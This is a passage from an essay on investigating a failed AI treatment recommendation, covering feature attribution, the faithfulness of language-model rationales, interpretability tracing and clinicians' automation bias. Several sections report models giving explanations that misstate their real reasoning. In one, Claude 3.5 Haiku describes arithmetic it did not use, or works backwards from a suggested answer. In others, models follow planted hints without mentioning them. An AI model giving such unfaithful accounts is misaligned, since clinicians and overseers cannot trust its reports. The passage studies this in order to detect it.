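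Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the point with an imaginary fracture detector. Every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every X-ray without one carries the letter L, and the network uses only the letters. A faithful heat map would highlight the letter instead of the fracture, so it would never score a hit. A useless heat map that highlighted bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture, and a radiologist would probably prefer it.

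### What attributions do well

The imaginary detector resembles real ones. Wienholt and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues on a pneumonia model that sometimes relied on the left and right markers on X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues on Covid-19 models that used such markers or the borders of the image. In Wienholt and colleagues' own study, the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung from one X-ray. Their own map and three conventional kinds all highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the network had evidently learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease.

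Defenders of attributions can accept every result above and still argue that the maps help people find things to test, which is the best argument for them. Nobody would have thought to replay the case without the chest tube if the maps hadn't highlighted it. An engineer could then erase the tube from the image and see whether the diagnosis disappeared. The same applies to a table of inputs. If SHAP attributed a large part of the prediction to the clinic's postcode, a reviewer would want to know why, even if the exact amount depended on the comparison group.

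A surprising attribution is usually more useful than a reassuring one. A good model would be expected to highlight the infected part of a lung, but so would an edge detector or a method that favours lungs. A map that highlights a chest tube is stronger evidence that the model relies on the wrong feature, though it still needs a test because an edge detector might highlight the tube too. By the same reasoning, "reduced kidney function" at the top of the woman's list should barely change anyone's opinion of the software.

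### Attribution for estimated treatment effects

To explain why the software preferred A to B, we need to separate prognostic from predictive patient characteristics. Prognostic characteristics, usually including severe illness, affect the chance of recovery whatever the treatment. Predictive characteristics, such as having bacteria that resist A but not B, change how much better one treatment is than the other. Attributing the difference between the predictions for A and B to patient characteristics should pick out the predictive ones, whereas attributing the 80% prediction alone mixes both kinds.

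In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022), Jonathan Crabbé, Alicia Curth and colleagues tested whether attribution identifies the predictive characteristics, which are the ones that change a treatment's effect. Nobody knows which characteristics are truly predictive in real patients, so the researchers took real records and simulated the outcomes, deciding in advance which characteristics would change the effect. They trained several kinds of treatment-effect model on the results and measured how much of the attribution went to the right characteristics. They could make the task harder, for example by strengthening the influence of the prognostic characteristics or by making the simulated doctors choose treatments according to the patients' condition.

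This tests the model and the attribution together. If the attribution assigns a large amount to a prognostic characteristic, the model may have wrongly treated that characteristic as predictive, and the attribution may accurately reflect that error. A hospital can't run the same check on its own patients, but it can ask the vendor for results on simulated patients.

Attribution also can't correct a distorted estimate. In the earlier example with mild and severe infections, A's ten-point lead came entirely from doctors' choices. SHAP would divide those ten points among age, kidney function and the other inputs, and the amounts would add up to ten, even though A had no real advantage.

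### Testing an explanation

An investigator who receives an attribution can first check whether the amounts plus the average equal the score on the clinician's screen, as they should. If they don't, the vendor may have used a different version of the model or a different scale. SHAP software often works in log-odds, a scale on which an 80% chance is about 1.39 and a 70% chance is about 0.85, so amounts that look like percentage points may be in log-odds instead.

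Next she can rerun the case, changing inputs one at a time and in pairs, including some that received almost no credit in the attribution. In the two-input model, age makes no difference to the average score until kidney function is known, and she would see this only by running all four combinations in the table. She can also repeat the attribution with a different random seed, comparison group and method. If kidney function ranks first in one version and last in another, her report should give both results and the settings that produced them.

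With the vendor's help, she can test the attribution method itself. The quickest check is to scramble the model. A more demanding one is to train a copy of the model on records in which, say, the clinic's postcode determines the outcome, and confirm with replays that the copy uses the postcode. If the method doesn't rank the postcode near the top for that copy, she has little reason to trust it on the original.

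For an image, she can erase the highlighted area and compare the effect with erasing an area of the same size elsewhere. But a black rectangle on an X-ray is unlike anything the model saw in training, and that alone may change the score. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on images with the highlighted areas removed, to see whether its accuracy falls. That solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the retrained model is not the one that advised on the patient. It is often better to replace the area with something ordinary, such as a patch of normal lung in place of the chest tube, and to try several replacements in case one of them itself affects the score.

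## Getting reasons from a language model

Suppose the clinic's software had used a language model instead of a prediction model. The clinician typed in a summary of the woman's case, the software added an excerpt from a treatment guideline to the prompt, and the model recommended A. Underneath, it wrote, "A is preferred because of this patient's reduced kidney function." The clinician doesn't need SHAP to get a reason from this system, because the model has already given one in plain English. But the model could have written the same sentence even if her kidney function had not affected the recommendation.

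### Rationale, reasoning text and later explanation

"The model's reasons" can refer to any of three texts. The first is the rationale stated in the answer, which the clinician saw. The second is a longer reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, that many current models write before they answer. The third is the new explanation the model generates if somebody asks it "Why did you recommend A?" once the woman is in hospital.

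A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next, so reasoning text that comes before the recommendation can influence it. A rationale that comes after the words "give A" cannot influence that recommendation, although it may still correctly describe what did. A hospital should save the reasoning text if it can, but many vendors hide it or show only a summary. It should save the rationale separately, because the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such differences in open-weight models, whose internal numbers (the "weights") anyone can download.

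An explanation requested after the failure is the weakest evidence of why the model recommended the treatment. In a new conversation, the model has no record of the woman's visit except what the reviewer pastes in. It can only compose reasons that fit the case and the recommendation, as it could for somebody else's recommendation. A reviewer can check this by pasting in the same case and telling the model that it recommended B. If it defends B just as confidently, its defence of A is little evidence of why it recommended A. If the original conversation is still open, the model can also draw on the internal calculations behind its earlier text, but it may not.

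A language model's explanation of an answer can differ from the calculation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by different processes, and that it learned the explanations by imitating those in its training data. Medical textbooks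 are full of good explanations for prescribing antibiotics, so a model could easily repeat one of those when asked why it recommended an antibiotic, even if it had reached the recommendation another way.

### Planting a hint

The most common way to test a model's stated rationale is to ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and doesn't mention the hint in its explanation, the explanation has left out something that changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2023, when they steered models' answers with cues that the explanations never mentioned.

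Models trained to write out their reasoning seem to be better at disclosing what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) planted hints in general exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. But the rate depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a hospital couldn't infer much about a particular case from a vendor's single figure for how often its model discloses influences.

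Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried the test on medical questions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and gave them to three commercial models. They then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was right, the models scored 99% or 100%. When it was wrong, most of the answers followed it:

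| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

The researchers searched for mentions with a program that recognises certain phrases, so they may have missed some subtle ones. It is also unclear how much the result shows about medical reasoning, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and a model may treat "the correct answer is B" as an instruction. A subtler cue, making B the correct answer to every example question, had almost no effect, and the models hardly ever chose B wrongly on the next question.

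A clinician can give the model a hint without meaning to. If the woman's clinician typed "planning to start A, any concerns?", the recommendation may partly reflect that plan. The engineer can delete those words and rerun the case. If the model then usually recommends B, the original recommendation was much less of a second opinion than it appeared to be.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counters that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right, because an account can leave out one influence and describe the others correctly. In an investigation, though, the omitted influence may be the one the hospital most needs to know about.

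### Altering the reasoning text

Another test is to alter the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes how researchers did this by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Lanham and colleagues inferred from such experiments that if the answer stays the same without the text, the model had in effect chosen it before writing the text, and there is no strong reason to trust the text as an explanation of the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and fell in larger models.

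The measure has a weakness, which the title alludes to with the word "disguised". A capable model may not need the reasoning text to answer an easy question, so its answer may stay the same when the text is removed, even if the text correctly describes the grounds for the answer. A changed answer is better evidence because it shows that the text had some effect.

A hospital can rarely run this test because it requires control over what the model writes before it answers, which many vendors don't allow. Changing the facts of the case requires only ordinary access to the model.

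### Changing the fact that the rationale cites

The rationale on the woman's screen cites her kidney function, so the engineer reruns the case with normal kidney results. The engineer also reruns it without the guideline excerpt, which the rationale doesn't mention. She runs each version 100 times.

| Version of the case | Recommends A | Recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 98 | 2 |
| Kidney function normal | 97 | 3 |
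| Guideline excerpt removed | 20 | 80 |

By the formula for the probability of necessity, the probability that the model would not have recommended A if kidney function had been normal, given that it did recommend A, is between 1% and 3%. The corresponding probability for removing the excerpt is between 80% and 82%. Even with only 100 runs of each version, no plausible error would reverse that comparison. The stated rationale was plausible but unfaithful, since the recommendation came mainly from a passage the software had put in the prompt.

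Before she reports this, the engineer needs to rule out other explanations. The woman's record may show her kidney disease in several places, such as a list of diagnoses, an old letter and the reduced doses of her other drugs. If the engineer changed only the latest blood result, the model still had plenty of evidence of poor kidney function, so she has to change all of it. She should also replace the excerpt with an unrelated passage of similar length, in case the model reacts to any large change in the prompt.

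Then she should make both changes at once, removing the excerpt and giving the patient normal kidneys. Suppose the model then recommends A in only 2 of 100 runs instead of 20. The patient's kidney function did favour A, but the excerpt favoured it so strongly that the kidneys made no difference while the excerpt was there. The rationale would then have named a real influence that did not matter in this case. The repair is the same, since somebody still has to find out why the software chose that excerpt.

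### Medical studies of cited reasons

Researchers have run a simpler version of this test on hundreds of exam questions. Afolabi and colleagues told their three models to answer each of the 100 MedQA questions in up to five steps and support each step with a short quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Strictly speaking, this removed the facts that the steps cited, although *A rubric landscape* describes it as removing steps of reasoning.

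Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The paper also reports that removing a fact corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and treats this as likely evidence of unfaithful explanations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT originally got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so its correction rate depends on very few questions, and the difference for the other two models could be due to chance. Overall accuracy still fell by one to five percentage points for all three models.

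*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. The models included GPT-4o-mini, two models trained on medical texts (MedGemma and OpenBioLLM) and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, with rates ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for DeepSeek-R1. Deleting symptoms changed the answer least often (19.2%), and deleting anatomical findings changed it most often (31.8%).

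Bolla and colleagues report that correct answers had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. When the model was right, 21.2% of the cited concepts changed the answer, compared with 39.8% when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in at least four of the six models. They suggest that a model can reach a right answer by a shortcut and then produce a plausible justification for it.

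One of two simpler explanations is that easy questions contain more evidence than the model needs. For example, a question might describe crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a blood test that shows damaged heart muscle. A model that answers "heart attack" can lose any one of these facts and still have good grounds for its answer. The test would count all three as unused, although the model may have relied on them all. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their scores did rise with the difficulty of the question.

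The other explanation is chance. If a model gives its usual answer in only 60% of runs, it will give a different one 40% of the time even when no concept has been removed. The score doesn't subtract these changes, so each one counts as proof that a concept mattered. This would inflate the scores of models whose answers vary more, and those models are more often wrong. It would also help explain why the score was lower when a model answered more consistently, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign of stable shortcuts.

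In their worked example, a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, the researchers count three of GPT-4o-mini's five cited concepts as causal. In the paper's summary of the case, two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions rather than findings, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

Both studies give good reason not to assume that a cited fact affected the answer. They don't establish that 77% or 90% of the reasons models give are false. To find that out, researchers would have to remove facts in combination and compare the results with repeated runs of the unaltered question, as the engineer did in the woman's case.

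Asking a second model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem either. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Differences in wording may account for much of this, since even two runs of the same model shared only about 3% to 14% of their concepts. Still, a second model's also recommending A doesn't show that the first model's rationale was faithful.

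### The case for stated rationales

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view. They argue that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model gives a patient's age as the reason he probably has heart disease, a reader would expect its answer to be more likely to change for a much younger man. The researchers can then check what the model does.

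They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Three of the datasets are medical and cover heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The two cases in most pairs differed in at most two characteristics. Five language models tried to predict the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the improvement as

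gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of one third. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. It was highest on the diabetes data, at about 43%.

This is good evidence that explanations contain useful information on average, but not all of it needs to come from the model's own workings. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, a model's own explanation was better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this difference as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves, but it is small enough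 that someone who knew a model's answer, and not how the model reached it, could supply most of the benefit.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

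Mayne and colleagues also criticise planted hints as a test, because newer models follow them less and less often, which leaves little to measure. That may be true of subtle cues, but the models in Afolabi and colleagues' study followed most of the explicit wrong hints.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a rationale can give a fair idea of how a model treats patients in general and still name a fact that made no difference in this patient's case. The average doesn't help much in the woman's case, and none of these datasets required a model to choose between treatments. But the method works well for a single investigation. Before running any replays, the engineer can write down what the rationale implies, which is that the model should be much less likely to recommend A if the kidneys are normal. That prediction was wrong in 97 of 100 runs, and writing it down first prevents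 anyone from reinterpreting the rationale to fit the result.

### Tracing the computation

Replays show which inputs mattered, and tracing the model's internal computation can sometimes show how it used them. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They used the substitute to map which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the substitute is an approximation, they tested the map by suppressing features in the real model.

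In the researchers' main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect sight, were active inside the model, although the prompt did not contain the word. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

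When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. This is strong evidence that the model had used the idea of pre-eclampsia to choose its original answer. Its written rationale also named pre-eclampsia, so in this case the rationale was faithful at least in its main point.

Tracing can also expose a false account. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model's reasoning text looked like an ordinary calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but the map showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5.

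These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the maps captured only a small part of what the model did. The pre-eclampsia case is also a textbook one. In another example, the model suggested asking a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The map didn't show whether the model was comparing one heart condition with another or had simply associated heart trouble with chest pain.

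Later studies have applied related methods to models that anyone can download. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues traced diagnoses in Gemma2-2b, a small model from Google. They found that one process linked symptoms directly to a disease, while a second, parallel process went through intermediate medical ideas. A stated rationale could describe the second process accurately and leave out the first. They identified the features for correct and incorrect reasoning by hand from only ten cases, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

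Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, worked on a larger scale, with 11 open-weight models and up to 8,617 hospital discharge notes. They grouped the notes by main billing code into 17 broad categories of disease, such as circulatory and respiratory. In every model they found internal patterns that distinguished the categories. In one family of models, strengthening the right pattern produced one or two more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. Clinicians also compared answers without knowing how active the patterns had been. Where the difference in activity was largest, they preferred the answer with the stronger activity 76% of the time. This suggests the patterns are medically meaningful, but they are far too broad for the woman's case, because evidence that a model had classified her illness as respiratory would not explain why it preferred A to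 B.

All of this requires the model's weights, which a hospital that uses a commercial product doesn't have. It could ask the vendor to do the tracing, but would then have to trust the vendor's choice of what to show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that outside access isn't enough for a rigorous audit because finding the root cause of an error requires the model's internals. That is probably true of errors within the model, but in the woman's case the engineer used 300 ordinary runs to trace the recommendation to a guideline excerpt, and a hospital can correct an excerpt without knowing anything about features.

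### Checking the citations

If a rationale also cites sources, a reviewer needs to check whether each source exists, supports the claim, and influenced the advice.

Checking whether a paper cited by the model exists usually takes minutes, but the reviewer should check the authors and date as well as the title. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Accurate details don't prove that the model consulted the source. The same researchers traced how the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. It used some of the same features that it uses to add 36 and 59, in effect adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began.

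Somebody has to read the source to check whether it supports the statement. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues reported using an automated checker, which they compared with doctors' judgements, to test GPT-4o's answers to medical questions. About 30% of the individual statements were not supported by the sources GPT-4o cited, even when it could search the web. A working link to a respectable journal can lead to an article that does not support the statement, or that applies only to other patients, as with the chemotherapy study that Watson cited.

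Even a real source that supports the claim may not have influenced the advice. Some products search for articles first and put them in the prompt, where they can affect the answer. Others write the answer first and then look for articles that support it. The log should show which happened. If the source was in the prompt, the engineer can remove it or reverse its conclusion, then replay the case. If the advice stays the same, the source may still be a good reason to give A, but the model would probably have recommended A without it.

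The guideline excerpt in the woman's case would have passed all three checks if the rationale had cited it. The guideline exists, it recommends A for patients with records like hers, and it changed the recommendation in most of the runs. But suppose the software cut off the guideline's next sentence, which advises a different drug for anyone who has recently taken a related antibiotic. The engineer can restore that sentence and run the case another 100 times with the antibiotic history still blank. If the output now usually includes an instruction to ask about recent antibiotics before prescribing A, the missing sentence helps explain why the software never prompted the clinician to ask.

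## Why the clinician followed the recommendation

The woman's clinician may have prescribed A because the software recommended it, or he may have already chosen it. Her file may never show which. Researchers can study the question in groups of doctors by planting errors in the advice and counting how many doctors repeat them.

### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's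 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Only three of the six recommendations were wrong, so the 14-point fall in the average implies a fall of about 28 points on the flawed cases, if the errors didn't affect the other three. The trial's comparison doesn't justify its conclusion that automation bias caused the whole difference. The comparison group had correct advice, so some of the gap may be help that the other group missed. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT completely might have scored below one who followed good advice.

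*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctor could see the assistant's suggestions in a random selection of these. In the rest, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden, so the researchers still knew when it was wrong. When it was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations with visible suggestions and 38.8% of those with hidden ones. The difference could be due to chance, and at least one author lists the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation.

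The 38.8% matters to an investigator because it shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion. By the same formula for the probability of necessity, if a doctor saw a wrong suggestion and gave the same diagnosis, the probability that he would not have given it without the suggestion is at least (55.8 − 38.8) / 55.8, or 30%, and at most 100%. If the difference between the groups is due to chance, the 30% minimum no longer holds.

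An AI system's label can influence doctors' treatment decisions even when they see results that contradict it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned each result immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the right answer for both was 50.

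At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients with the favourable label would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because the physicians had treated more of them. The physicians' own experience therefore seemed to confirm the labels. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anybody, and the physicians did not notice that either. They saw only the labels and the results, whereas a real doctor would know far more about the patient and the drug. But if the woman's clinician says the software has always been right about A, this may only mean that he gives A to most patients, sees most of them recover, and never finds out how they would have done on B.

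Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

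There is less evidence from ordinary practice, and some of it points against deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The researchers call the evidence compelling, but it is weaker than that, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway. Clinicians also reject good advice, as the clinical officers in Kenya often did with red alerts. So an investigator shouldn't start by assuming that the clinician deferred to the software.

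### Reconstructing the decision

The most valuable evidence is a record of the clinician's judgement before the advice appeared. He may have left a draft prescription, a message to a colleague, or the words "planning to start A" in the prompt. If no such record survives, the investigator can look at what he prescribed before the clinic installed the software. If he gave A to nine out of ten similar patients during that period, he would probably have given it to this woman without any advice.

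She also needs to know how he received the advice. A recommendation already on the screen when the woman walked in could have shaped which questions he asked, while one that appeared after he had examined her could only have changed his conclusion. The wording can matter too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians agreed more often with software that gave them instructions than with software that presented the same sort of information neutrally.

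The system's log will show how long the clinician took to sign the prescription, but not why. If he signed 12 seconds after the recommendation appeared, he may have been careless, or he may already have chosen A. If he took much longer, he may have been on the telephone about somebody else. The log is more informative about what he checked. It may show whether he opened the list of past prescriptions, though that list would not have included the earlier antibiotic. Questions asked aloud aren't logged, so the investigator should ask the woman and anyone who came with her, separately from the clinician, whether he asked about recent antibiotics.

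Finally, she has to establish whether he could realistically have rejected the advice. The clinic may have had no B in stock, required a senior doctor's approval for it, or sent the manager a weekly list of overrides. *From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that a clinician provides oversight only if he has the knowledge to judge the advice, the mental capacity to consider it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Greengrass, drawing on work by Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes a doctor's ability to recognise an error from his ability to correct it without disproportionate effort. In the woman's case, correcting the error would have taken one click on B, but recognising it required a fact that was not in her record.

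The clinician may also have followed the recommendation because it was hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that found people more likely to defer to software when its output is harder to corroborate. The clinician had no way to check the 80% chance of success during the woman's appointment, unlike her kidney results, which he could check in seconds.

### Memory and the written note

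If asked why he chose A, the clinician may misremember, because he now knows that A failed. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The clinician may therefore sincerely remember doubts about A that he never had. He may also remember relying on the software more than he did, since that would make the failure seem less his fault.

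Knowing the outcome affects reviewers too. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary, while others read about the same care but with a permanent injury. They rated the care "appropriate" about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent. A hospital could reduce this effect by asking an outside clinician to judge the decision from the file as it stood on the day of the visit, before telling them what happened next.

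People can also misjudge what influenced them at the time. Myura Nagendran and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *npj Digital Medicine*, with 86 intensive-care doctors who prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple explanation of which patient characteristics had influenced it. The AI recommendations shifted the doses that doctors chose, but how useful a doctor said the explanations were did not correlate with how much they had affected that doctor's prescriptions. One trainee in the German interview study, *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." The trainee may well be right, but an interview can't establish that. Three participants in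 the same study acknowledged a case in which a model's output had come close to influencing them strongly.

A note written before the outcome is much better evidence. The most useful note would record what the clinician had in mind before he saw the advice, what the software recommended, what he checked, what he couldn't find out, why he accepted or rejected the advice, and what would make him change the treatment. For the woman, it could be as short as this:

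The clinician diagnosed pneumonia and was leaning towards A before opening the software, which gave A 80% and B 70%. When asked, the patient reported taking no antibiotics in the last three months, and the clinician had no access to the other clinic's records. The clinician started A at a dose reduced for the patient's kidneys. The plan was to follow up by phone in 48 hours and send the patient to hospital if they got worse.

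From that note, the investigator would know that the software had not changed the clinician's plan, and that he had asked the right question but received a wrong answer. If the note read only "A as per decision support", she would learn almost nothing, because he could have written that whether he had thought hard about the choice or not at all.

Clinicians won't write six sentences about every prescription. It would be quicker for them to enter a provisional choice with one click before the software shows its recommendation. The clinic would then have a record of that choice, the most important item on the list, for every patient, including those who recovered. Software that writes notes automatically could make matters worse by copying the model's stated rationale into the record under the clinician's name, where a later reader may mistake it for the clinician's own reasoning.

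Clinicians may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect somebody to use the notes against them. Greengrass argues that a record of a clinician's reasoning is useful for learning only if the clinician can express uncertainty freely, and so proposes keeping such records separate from assessments of competence. That would protect honesty but also keep the best evidence from the investigator. A reasonable compromise might be to put the facts (the provisional choice, the questions asked and the answers) in the patient's record and keep the clinician's reflections on their own thinking in a separate training file.

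### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

Many people hope that clinicians who can see the software's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

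Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their other results give little support to that. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. The radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis and paid little attention to whether the reasons for it were correct.

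Part of the improvement may have come from GPT-4 itself, which diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. The list of five diagnoses was the most dangerous format, since radiologists adopted its first suggestion 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

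In a larger test, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with severe breathing problems had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the biased model reduced the 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. In the original results, accuracy fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw a heat map. Most of the harm therefore remained, even though the heat maps highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which was a visible clue that something was wrong with the model.

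Experiments on the choice of treatment have had similar results. Maia Jacobs and colleagues, writing in *Translational Psychiatry* in 2021, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. They counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with a panel of experts. Overall, the recommendations did not make clinicians significantly more accurate. When the explanation was brief and easy to understand, the kind most vendors would want to display, wrong recommendations made clinicians significantly less accurate than they were without a recommendation. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation did not increase the recommendation's influence on the doses.

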